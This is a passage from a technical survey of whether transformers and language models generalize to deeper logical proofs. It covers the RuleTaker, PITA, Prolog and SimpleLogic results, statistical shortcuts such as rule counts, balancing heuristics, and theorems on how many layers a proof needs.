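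The deep implications probably explain little of the difference, because they are rare and a depth-4 step looks much like any other. The iterative model also had fewer examples, roughly 50,000 judging by the average number of implications per theory, compared with about 70,000 questions for the all-at-once model. A strict test would exclude every theory with an implication deeper than 3, because cutting the sequences short instead would teach the model to write "None" too early.

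Errors accumulate as proofs get longer. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a five-step chain is correct with probability p⁵. The measured 87.8% at depth 5 then corresponds to p ≈ 97.4%, since 0.974⁵ ≈ 0.88. At that rate, a 20-step proof would be correct about 59% of the time.

The calculation is crude because the model's errors don't compound at a constant rate. One-step proofs were 95.4% correct, which would predict 79% at depth 5. The actual decline is slower, so mistakes probably cluster in particular theories or kinds of rule. In the open-world data, accuracy barely falls up to depth 4 and then drops by ten percentage points at depth 5, which a constant error rate can't produce.

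A wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer. The iterative model answered 98.9% of the depth-5 questions correctly, so most of its incorrect proofs still reached the right conclusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar mismatch when language models checked proofs. Their accuracy held steady as proofs got longer, or declined more slowly than the exponential decay that independent errors would cause.

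Iteration also takes a lot of computation. The model derives everything it can before the program looks for the query, which takes about eleven runs for an average D5 theory, even if the query follows from a single rule. The input grows by one sentence per run, and in a few cases it reached T5's default limit of 512 tokens. Tafjord and colleagues suggest exploring promising conclusions first or working backward from the query, though a backward search would need guidance too.

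### When writing a longer proof hurts

The iterative version of ProofWriter relies on an outside program to restart the model after every step. Most language models instead write all their steps in one continuous output that grows with each step. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested whether writing this way helps with proofs longer than those in training. Their PITA dataset has over 23 million statements of propositional logic with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

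PITA is a comparison case because its task differs from RuleTaker's. Its statements are nested formulas without a separate list of facts and rules, and it measures depth by counting the distinct states a proof search visits, including dead ends. The researchers fine-tuned language models on problems up to the median proof length and tested them on longer ones. One version learned to write the proof and then the label ("true" or "false"), and the other learned to write only the label.

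They used four families of statements, which differ in depth and breadth. A broad family contains many different statements of the same size. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole family and 32 billion for the rest:

| Family | Shape | Direct answer (%) | Written proof first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | broad, shallow | 78.6 | 88.3 |
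| Implications only | broad, shallow | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| Finding an item in a list of alternatives | narrow, deeper | 100 | 96.6 |
| Pigeonhole problems | narrow, deepest | 83.4 | 36.6 |

In pigeonhole problems, the task is to decide whether two pigeons must share a hole, and the proofs can be exponentially long. The proof-writing model failed to reach an answer within its 32,000-token limit in 49.4% of these cases, and each unfinished output counted as an error. In the list family, the small deficit comes almost entirely from unfinished outputs. The evidence that depth makes writing out the proof harmful therefore comes mainly from the pigeonhole problems, where the main difficulty is finishing within the token limit.

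The gap for implications is also smaller than it looks. In that family, 99% of training statements but only 14% of test statements are true, which penalizes a model that has learned to favor "true". If true and false statements count equally, the advantage of writing shrinks from 42 points to between 7 and 11. Counting them equally doesn't change which approach does better in any of the four families.

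Writing out the proof at test time appears to help beyond any benefit from training on proofs. Tong and colleagues took a model that had learned to write proofs and trained copies of it further, some to answer directly and some to keep writing proofs. On the two broad families, the copies that kept writing proofs had higher median accuracy, at 82% against 69% on one and 57% against 30% on the other.

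Correct labels again outnumbered correct proofs. On 100 of the longer implication problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 59 labels right, but Lean could verify the whole written search for only 23 of those. The model labeled 37 statements true and gave a valid proof for only one of them. The gap was much smaller on the list problems, where Lean could verify the search for 86 of the 95 correct labels.

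Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in one-layer transformers that learned B separate chains of D symbols and then judged whether one symbol leads to another. These networks store the chains in their weights rather than reasoning over rules in the input. As B grew, the accuracy of direct answers at distances longer than those in training fell in proportion to 1/B². Networks that first listed every symbol in the relevant chain kept their accuracy. However, the longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only to the square root of its width when it listed the symbols first, because the relevant symbol is harder to pick out of a long list.

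All of these models learned to imitate fixed proofs. Many current language models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and lets the models develop their own way of writing steps. PITA's results may therefore not carry over to them.

### Language models with and without written steps

Tests of general language models usually put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model on the task. An early dataset for this was PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He built from invented worlds described in formal logic, with proofs of up to five steps. PrOntoQA-OOD, which Saparov and colleagues released in 2023, added a complete set of deduction rules and proofs that combine them. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) used PrOntoQA-OOD with three or eight worked examples before each question. Because the pretraining text may contain proofs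 of any depth, such tests measure how far a model can reason, but not whether it can go beyond the depths it saw in training.

Vompa and Tammet compared direct answers and written steps in several open models with about 30 billion parameters, using problems up to depth 6. They sampled the problems in two ways. Rule-Priority (RP) sampling picks facts, rules and a query at random and then computes the label. Label-Priority (LP) sampling first assigns truth values to the statements and then builds rules to match. They explained forward chaining in both prompts, but told the model to show its steps in one and to output only the conclusion in the other.

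With direct answers, accuracy on LP problems dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing, from depth 2 onward, and accuracy on RP problems fell below 70% beyond depth 2. With written steps and a budget of 10,000 tokens, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both kinds at every depth. This shows that Qwen 3 can apply the rules but can't do enough of the work in a single pass. IBM's Granite still did poorly with written steps. Models that Vompa and Tammet trained from scratch also generalized further beyond their training horizon when they wrote out the steps.

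The pattern extends to mathematics. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted problems from the MATH benchmark by the number of equations they involve. Without writing out steps, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45.5% of problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With written steps, it solved 82–88% regardless of the number of equations.

Models that write out their steps also fail on much deeper problems. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning models on rule problems up to depth 22, written in the programming language Prolog. Half of the queries were provable, and the researchers made the other half unprovable by altering one fact that the proof needed. Each statement was the conclusion of at most one rule, so a model never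 had to choose between rules.

Most of the models scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12 and then declined sharply, while GPT-5.5 remained accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show the current limit. Accuracy doesn't always fall this sharply on deep proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* had models fill in hidden parts of formal proofs and found only a gentle decline with proof length for the top four, and almost none for Gemini 3.1.

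Deeper Prolog problems are also longer, with the median input rising from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. Rules often have several conditions, and the proof of a provable query uses every rule and fact in the problem, so a depth-22 proof takes far more than 22 rule applications. Most of the models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, which left little room to work through such a proof in full. A higher limit might raise the scores.

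To separate depth from input length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, so input length alone can't explain why deeper questions are harder. Length also mattered, since the same models scored 99.1% on depth-0 questions in the original short programs. Deeper questions still required more rule applications in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longest branch's length.

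As depth increased, many models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, usually by claiming that the program did not support a condition when it did. Among 91 of its correct rejections, only 11% of the written traces identified the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries at that depth. The summaries that OpenAI provides instead of its full reasoning identified the missing fact in 34 of those cases.

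## Shortcuts that can look like depth generalization

A correct answer is good evidence that a model found a proof only if the model had no easier way to get the answer. Randomly generated problems often provide an easier way, because theories that prove the query tend to look slightly different from theories that don't. Zhang and colleagues tested how much BERT relies on such differences. They trained it on every depth they tested and changed only the procedure for sampling problems between training and testing. At depth 6, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 57.3%.

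### Two ways to sample the same problems

Zhang and colleagues call their problem space SimpleLogic. Each problem consists of facts about Alice, if-then rules and a query, all using adjectives from a list of 150. The problems don't use negation, each rule has one to three conditions, and a query counts as false if the facts and rules don't prove it. A fixed template turns the logic into text, so the model doesn't have to handle varied wording.

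If problems were drawn uniformly from this space, over 99.99% would have the maximum of 30 predicates and 120 rules, because there are vastly more large theories than small ones. Rule-Priority (RP) and Label-Priority (LP) sampling both avoid this by choosing the problem size first, but they differ in the steps that follow.

Suppose RP randomly picks the facts "kind" and "young" and these rules:

- kind → calm
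- kind ∧ young → quick
- tall ∧ kind → rich

Forward chaining shows that Alice is calm and quick, while nothing proves that she is tall or rich. RP then picks one of the six statements as the query.

LP assigns the answers first. For example, it might label "kind", "young", "calm" and "quick" as provable and "tall" and "rich" as unprovable. It then makes "kind" and "young" facts and adds rules consistent with those labels. It can add tall ∧ kind → rich, because "tall" is unprovable, but not kind → rich, which would prove "rich". LP can therefore generate the same problem as RP. Both samplers can generate every problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities.

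In larger problems, LP also arranges the statements in levels. Provable statements get a rule whose conditions are provable statements one level down, and unprovable statements get a rule with unprovable conditions. LP then adds random rules, which hide this structure. An unprovable query can have a long chain of rules leading to it, much like a provable one, but the chain doesn't start from facts.

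### Accuracy when the sampler changes

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 560,000 problems with each sampler and trained a separate BERT-base model on each. They also trained a third model on both datasets together. The table gives accuracy (%) by proof depth, with the training data named before the arrow and the test data after it:

| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
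|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

The rules of logic are the same for both samplers, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on problems from either one. The model trained on LP gets 99.0% of depth-6 LP problems right but only 53.0% of depth-2 RP problems. Its accuracy on RP then rises again with depth. A model that runs out of steps would be expected to get worse with depth, although a changing mix of provable and unprovable queries could also cause the rise.

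Training on both datasets fixes both failures but doesn't carry over to a third sampler, LP*, a slight variation on LP with more alternative routes to a proof. Vompa and Tammet, who also use LP*, say it has more circular dependencies between rules. In LP's levels, the rule leading to an unprovable statement has only unprovable conditions, so a model can reject the rule by checking any one of them. In LP*, the same kind of rule can have both provable and unprovable conditions. But LP* isn't harder for every model, since those that Vompa and Tammet trained on RP alone usually score higher on LP* than on LP. The poor results in the last column therefore probably come from the mismatch with the training data.

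### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Without "not", an extra rule can add proofs but never remove them, so for a given set of statements and facts, a theory with more rules tends to prove more. In RP, the query is provable in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model can therefore do quite well on theories with many rules by always answering "true". Zhang and colleagues found that the share of provable queries also rises with the number of rules in LP and in uniformly sampled problems, but the curve has a different shape in each, so guesses that suit one sampler will often be wrong on another.

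They call such a quantity a statistical feature. The number of facts is another, for the same reason. The branching factor is a less obvious one. It is roughly the average number of predicates per rule, counting each fact as a rule of length one. Rules with many conditions are harder to satisfy, and in RP the share of provable queries falls as the branching factor rises.

To test whether BERT uses the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of RP in which that number reveals nothing. For every rule count up to 80, which covers 90% of RP, they discarded problems until half of those left were provable. They kept the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset unchanged, which meant generating 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000. Accuracy (%) at depth 6 changed as follows:

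| Trained on | Tested on RP | Tested on balanced RP | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from 95.5% to 88.3% entirely to the lost rule-count cue. But part of the drop may occur because the balanced problems are somewhat harder, since even the model trained on balanced RP does worse on them than on ordinary RP. That model's gain on LP is clearer evidence that the cue had interfered with learning. Its accuracy still falls by 29 points between RP and LP, however, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure.

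Removing the other features in the same way quickly increases the number of candidate problems needed. If a share p of the problems with some property are provable, a balanced set of the original size needs about 0.5/(1 − p) times as many candidates. Among RP problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the multiple is about 5.5. Adding a narrow range of branching factors raises p to 0.975 and the multiple to 20, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises them to 0.991 and 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is infeasible, especially as some may be too complex for anyone to think of. Their calculation only covers filtering an existing generator's output, so it doesn't rule out building balanced problems directly.

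### What this means for tests of unseen depths

The standard RuleTaker experiment takes its shallow training questions and deep test questions from the same generator. If the shallow questions contain a cue to the answer, the deep ones may well contain it too, and a model that relies on it will then score well at depths it wasn't trained on.

Vompa and Tammet, for example, trained an eight-layer decoder to answer RP problems directly, using problems up to depth 6. At depths 7–12 it scored 77.0% on RP, which looks like fair generalization to unseen depths, but 49.4% on LP, about chance. Even at the depths used in training, 0–6, it scored only 56.8% on LP. The procedure it uses on RP at depth 12 therefore doesn't work for rule problems in general.

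The rule count can't explain RuleTaker's results in the same way. Each RuleTaker theory comes with about as many true questions as false ones, so a property of the theory alone is almost no help in predicting the answer. A property of the query, such as how many rules conclude it, could still help. The near-perfect scores at depths 4 and 5 could therefore come from real chaining, from a cue of this kind, or from a mixture, and another test from the same generator wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

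A failure is just as easy to misread. The same decoder gets 87.6% on RP at depths 0–6. Its accuracy drops by 11 points on deeper RP problems, by 31 when the sampler changes to LP at familiar depths, and by 38 on LP at depths 7–12. Someone who ran only the last test would naturally conclude that the decoder can't handle long proofs, even though changing the sampler alone lowers accuracy more than increasing depth alone. A test has to change depth and sampler separately to show how much each contributes to a failure. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) similarly holds out input length and structural depth separately, in a different family of tasks such as finding the deepest path in a structure. Small transformers that were nearly perfect on familiar problems failed on both, and did worse on new structures.

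Changing the names in a problem can cause a failure unrelated to depth. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on RP-style problems with written forward-chaining steps, then replaced the names of the statements with tokens that had never occurred in training. The models struggled to tell the new names apart because training had made the vectors they use to represent and output these tokens nearly identical. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' vectors by at most 1 − ηλ + ηr²p, where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), r the maximum length of the final hidden state, and p the highest probability that the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches zero and the factor drops below one, so the distance shrinks. Generalization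 returned when the researchers made copying easier, used more varied names in training, and froze or periodically reset these vectors.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that passing on any fixed number of samplers is not enough. Ordinary training aims for a low average error on one distribution, while a deduction procedure should be correct on every valid input. They call being correct on every valid input exact learning, and show that it is equivalent to doing well on the worst possible distribution. BERT's failure on LP* after it had mastered RP and LP fits this argument. But a single wrong answer is enough to miss exact learning, so a model can fall short of it and still solve most deep problems by chaining rules.

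### Choosing problems where counting doesn't help

Before SimpleLogic, Richardson and Sabharwal had found a way to weaken the rule-count cue. Their models decide whether a set of rules is consistent. Almost every random set is consistent when there are few rules per variable, and almost every set is contradictory when there are many. The number of rules is a poor predictor of the answer only in the middle range, where the two outcomes are about equally likely. They drew their harder RuleTaker problems from this range.

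They trained copies of T5 on ten-variable problems from three sources: this middle range, the two extremes, where problems are easy, and a wide range without any selection. On test problems from the middle range, accuracy was 86.4% after training there, 77.1% after training on the extremes, and 78.7% after training on the unselected mix. The unselected mix was thus hardly better than training only on easy problems. Training on the middle range also gave the best result on easy problems, at 92.4%.

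Even with the better sampling, the model didn't learn a general procedure. After training on problems with 5 to 12 variables, it scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 variables, 61.4% with 40, and 51.8% with 50. Like the results on the harder RuleTaker problems, these scores provide little evidence about how well models follow longer chains of simple rules.

### Matched pairs with opposite answers

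Vompa and Tammet change the training problems. They balance unprovable queries by forward-chaining depth and use the r2 heuristic, which gives each training problem a near-copy with the opposite answer.

To make a provable query unprovable in RP, the heuristic removes rules or facts one at a time, each time choosing the removal that leaves the deepest chains, until the query can no longer be proved. It usually replaces what it removes. In the theory about Ada, for example, it could replace wise → glad with famous → glad. The theory would still have seven rules, one of them concluding "glad", but "Ada is glad" would be unprovable because nothing would prove that Ada is famous. To make an unprovable query provable, the heuristic adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

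Such pairs make it harder for a model to rely on simple counts. Suppose a linear classifier applies weights w to a problem's vector of counts φ. To separate two problems by a margin ε, it needs |w·Δφ| ≥ ε, where Δφ is the difference between their counts. This implies ‖w‖ ≥ ε/‖Δφ‖, so problems with more similar counts require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The inequality applies only to linear classifiers. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a transformer might learn to recognize which problems the heuristic has altered and keep using the old cues on the rest.

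The table shows how strongly several features correlate with provability, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Feature | RP, original | RP, altered copies | RP, combined | LP, original | LP, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 | −0.068 | −0.026 |
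| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |
| Rules per fact | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.003 |

The correlations shrink because the altered copies mostly have the opposite relationship, which cancels the original one. In RP, the number of rules that conclude the query still weakly predicts whether the query is provable. In the original columns, more facts go with provable queries in RP but with unprovable ones in LP, so a cue learned on one sampler can mislead on the other.

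Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models on RP up to depth 6 in many configurations, with and without r2. Some of the models learned to write out proofs as well as to answer directly. The table gives the average change in accuracy from adding r2, in percentage points, at the unseen depths 7–12:

| Type of answer | RP | LP | LP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, also trained on written proofs | −2.1 ± 1.1 | +9.2 ± 2.3 | +8.1 ± 3.4 |
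| Direct, not trained on written proofs | −23.0 ± 11.9 | +2.2 ± 2.0 | −5.7 ± 4.7 |
| Written steps | +3.8 ± 3.3 | +7.1 ± 7.0 | +3.9 ± 4.8 |

In the first row, r2 slightly lowers accuracy on the familiar sampler and raises it on the two new ones, as would be expected if the models had been using RP's cues at unseen depths. Even with r2, though, these models don't reliably solve deep problems, scoring only 57–63% on LP at depths 7–12.

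Models trained without written proofs often failed to learn the task at all on r2. The ordinary decoder that scored 87.6% on RP at depths 0–6 dropped to 53.9% on r2. Vompa and Tammet suggest that such a model depends on the cues to reduce its training error and has nothing else to learn from once they are gone. If so, much of the original 87.6% came from shortcuts. Alternatively, the paired problems may just be harder to learn from, because tiny edits reverse the answer.

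Since r2 doubles the number of training problems, the gains might come from the extra data. A control experiment compared models trained without r2, with r2 and the same total number of problems, and with r2 and twice as many. All of them answered directly and had also trained on written proofs. The figures are accuracies (%) averaged over three runs:

| Test problems | Without r2 | With r2, same number | With r2, twice as many |
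|---|---|---|---|
| LP, depths 0–6 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| LP, depths 7–12 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| LP*, depths 7–12 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| RP, depths 7–12 | 75.1 | 71.8 | 72.4 |

The gain on LP doesn't depend on extra data, but the gain on LP* almost disappears in this comparison, and the losses on RP are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. With written steps, r2 raised accuracy on LP at depths 7–12 from 71.8% to 77.9% using the same number of problems and to 82.9% using twice as many, so part of that benefit probably comes from more data.

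### Matching familiar pieces of a computation

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more elaborate shortcut than counting, in which transformers solve multi-step problems by recognizing pieces of computations they have seen before. Its tasks were multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum, so it is a comparison case rather than a test of chaining if-then rules. Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results, trained GPT-3 on problems with small graphs, and tested it on problems with deeper and wider ones. GPT-3 was almost perfect on the familiar sizes but failed on the larger ones, even when it had been trained with written steps.

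For each intermediate result in multiplication and the list task, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computation behind it appeared in the training data. These computations appeared there much more often when they came from problems the model got right than from problems it got wrong. This is a correlation, and common computations may also be easier. The model's written steps give some further support for a shortcut. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size the model hadn't trained on, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the working.

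Each SimpleLogic problem has new rules, so the same multi-step proof will seldom appear twice, which makes exact matching less plausible. But the shape of a proof can recur, and a model might learn common shapes instead of an inference step it can repeat.

Later work also shows that transformers can solve problems that need more steps than any they were trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer was trained with rewards for correct final answers on chains of length 12, where every example needed at most four steps. It then solved examples that needed up to 11. The test chains also had length 12, so input length was not a factor, but the training and test examples came from the same generator.

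## How many layers a proof of given depth needs

A model that answers directly can repeat an inference step only as often as its layers allow, so it can fail at a depth greater than any in training for two reasons. It may have enough layers for that depth, in which case some setting of the parameters would solve all problems of that depth, but training didn't find it. Or it may have too few layers, in which case no setting would solve them all, and better training data could at most improve the model's guesses.

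RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, far more than a depth-5 proof has steps, so it almost certainly has enough layers for RuleTaker's depth-5 questions. The depth-3 model's success therefore doesn't show what happens when a proof needs more layers than the model has. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models up to depth 6 and tested them on depths 7–12, and some of those test depths may need more than eight layers. If each layer performs one round of forward chaining, eight layers are too few for depths 9–12, and even a model that had learned forward chaining perfectly would do badly at those depths. The maximum depth a model can handle depends on how much of a proof one layer can do.

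### One round of forward chaining per layer

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem up to depth n − 2. Their proof sets the parameters by hand so that the first layer parses the text, the next n − 2 layers each perform one round of forward chaining, and the last layer reads off the answer.

The parsing layer turns each rule into a single vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a truth value of 0 or 1 and a signature, a list of numbers that identifies the statement. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, a dummy that is always true fills each empty slot. A fact P becomes the rule "true → P". The query Q becomes "Q → Q", and its vector is stored at the marker that opens the input.

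Each chaining layer works in two stages. First, three attention heads, one per condition slot, each match their condition's signature against the conclusions of all the rules. The attention score is at most 3β/4 for a different statement, β for the same statement if it is unproved, and 5β/4 if it is proved, where β is a large constant. Almost all the attention therefore goes to a proved copy of the statement if there is one. The head copies the truth value of the statement it attends to into the condition slot, with an error small enough that a proved condition gets at least 0.8 and an unproved one at most 0.2.

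In the second stage, the feed-forward network adds the three values to get a sum s and sets the truth value of the conclusion to

10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If three conditions are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any condition is unproved, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The network then clears the condition slots, and the next layer starts with the new conclusions available.

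In the theory about Ada, the first chaining layer marks "quick" and "calm" as true, the second adds "wise" and the third adds "glad". The parsing and output layers bring the total to five. Each chaining layer applies all the rules at once, so adding rules doesn't require more layers.

Zhang and colleagues built this network with the 12-layer architecture of BERT-base, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. The BERT they trained on RP had the same architecture, so a lack of layers can't explain its failure on depth-6 LP problems. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

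Vompa and Tammet's four-layer models show the same gap at depth 2. Models trained only to answer directly averaged 72% accuracy on depth-2 RP problems, with wide variation between the three runs, while those also trained on written proofs averaged 92%. Four layers can therefore do most of this task, so the lower score must come from training.

### Merging rules before using any facts

Forward chaining is not the only way to get through a chain. Suppose that A is a fact, E is the query, and the rules are A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E. Rule composition merges neighbouring rules in parallel and uses the fact only at the end:

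| Round | Forward chaining | Rule composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proves B | creates A→C, B→D, C→E |
| 2 | proves C | creates A→D, A→E, B→E |
| 3 | proves D | applies A→E to the fact A and proves E |
| 4 | proves E | |

Each round of merging doubles the number of original rules that one merged rule can cover. A chain of δ rules takes δ rounds of forward chaining but only about log₂ δ rounds of merging, plus a step to apply the fact. The difference is small here, but a chain of 64 rules takes 7 rounds instead of 64. Merging also never proves the intermediate facts B, C or D, which matters for attempts to read a proof's progress from hidden states.

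If a network can merge rules, it can handle deeper proofs than it could with one round of forward chaining per layer. An eight-layer model could then handle proofs of depth 9–12, at least when each rule has one condition.

### The cost of several conditions

To merge a rule that has two conditions, a reasoner must replace both. Suppose every statement is the conclusion of three rules. If each rule has one condition, the first round of merging turns each rule into three versions, so each statement ends up with nine merged rules. If each rule has two conditions, the first round turns each rule into 3 × 3 = 9 versions with up to four conditions each, so each statement ends up with 27 merged rules. In a second round, each condition can be replaced in 27 ways, so a single rule with four conditions has 27⁴ = 531,441 versions if none coincide.

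The number of one-condition rules can't keep growing like this, because a merged rule is an ordered pair of statements. With 30 statements, there are at most 870 such rules. If rules can have any number of conditions, any subset of the other 29 statements could imply a given conclusion, which allows over 500 million rules per conclusion.

Most of these merged rules are useless for answering the query. A reasoner could produce fewer of them by choosing which intermediate statements to eliminate first, but Vompa and Tammet point out that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They conclude that composition is plausible for chains of one-condition rules but soon becomes impractical when rules have several conditions.

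Complexity theory gives a more general reason to doubt that any parallel method will work for all rule problems. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input size n. NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors, working in parallel, can solve in a number of steps polynomial in log n. Inference with Horn rules is P-complete, so if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most researchers believe NC and P are different.

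Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) note in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, on that assumption, no transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n, or to any fixed power of log n, can solve every Horn problem. They state this for the problem of deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent, which is equivalent to the task here because a query follows from a theory exactly when adding the query's negation to the theory creates a contradiction.

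The difficulty must come from deep proofs, because forward chaining would finish in log n rounds if no proof were deeper than log n. The result also concerns inputs that grow without limit. With 30 statements, no proof can be deeper than 29, because each round of forward chaining must prove at least one new statement. By the n − 2 construction, 31 layers would be enough for every problem of that size.

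### Which problems the depth theorems cover

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that logarithmic depth is enough for rules with one condition. These rules form a directed graph, with a vertex for each statement and an arrow for each rule, and E follows from A exactly when a path leads from A to E. Their network records, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most 2^ℓ arrows connects them. To go from ℓ to ℓ + 1, it composes rules for all pairs at once, by checking for each pair (i, j) whether paths from i to k and from k to j are recorded for some vertex k.

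The construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n vertices, so 32 layers can handle 128 vertices. It also needs n³ blank padding tokens to store the midpoint checks (over two million for 128 vertices) and idealized attention that goes only to the highest-scoring tokens. For 30 statements, the formula gives 28 layers. Zhang and colleagues' construction needs no more than that up to depth 26, so logarithmic growth saves no layers on problems the size of SimpleLogic's. A design with fewer fixed layers might do better, since 15 of the 18 only work out which pair or triple of vertices each token represents.

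Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study the k-hop task, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of a symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats this k times. They prove that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough, and that transformers of limited size need this many if a conjecture holds. The conjecture is that parallel machines with limited memory need about log N rounds to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. They also show that log D layers, up to a constant factor, are enough to find the connected parts of a graph in which no two connected nodes are more than D steps apart. The number of layers therefore depends on the length of the paths instead of the size of the graph, but this result ignores the direction of the arrows, which matters for if-then rules.

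Merrill and Sabharwal's other main theorem covers regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading from left to right. For this case they also trained networks to track the combined effect of a sequence of reorderings of five objects, a problem known as A₅. For each network size, they recorded the greatest sequence length n at which the best run was at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed, the required number of layers followed d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93), so doubling the length took about five more layers. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven symbols to the length. All of these lengths also occurred in training, so the experiment measures what networks can learn at a given size and doesn't test unseen lengths.

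In some problems, each additional step requires another layer. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, study strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabba", which has three. They prove that a transformer with k + 1 layers can recognize strings with k + 1 blocks and that no transformer with k layers can. The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision outside attention and have no position encodings. A second version covers common position encodings, using a different family of strings.

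They also trained networks on a next-symbol version of the task, where the theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 blocks. Accuracy on six blocks was 37% with three layers and 100% with four, as predicted. Ten layers should be enough for 12 blocks, but the trained network reached only 62%. This is another case where suitable parameters exist but training doesn't reliably find them.

Two other theorems concern function composition, which means looking up one value, using it to look up another, and so on. A chain of one-condition rules has this form if each statement leads to only one other. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer can't compose two functions on n items if H(d + 1)p < n log n, where H is the number of heads, d the width of the vectors and p the number of bits per number. With H = 4, d = 64 and p = 32, a single layer can't do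 this once n reaches about 850.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the idea to more layers, again without relying on an unproved conjecture. They show that a decoder with L layers can't perform a version of the task that grows with L whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). The exponent shrinks so fast that, even for two layers and the same H, d and p, the theorem applies only when n is at least 2^3328. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle but sets no practical limit for the networks in this literature.

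A task that is impossible to solve perfectly can still be easy on most inputs. To distinguish such tasks from those that are hard on most inputs, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that a fixed-depth circuit, such as a transformer with a fixed number of layers, can reach on it. For A₅, they cite earlier work that puts the ceiling at chance, and their small transformers without written steps fell to that level once the input was too long for their number of layers. They don't calculate a ceiling for randomly sampled rule problems, where P-completeness alone doesn't prevent a shallow model from getting most answers right.

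### Accuracy with two, four and eight layers

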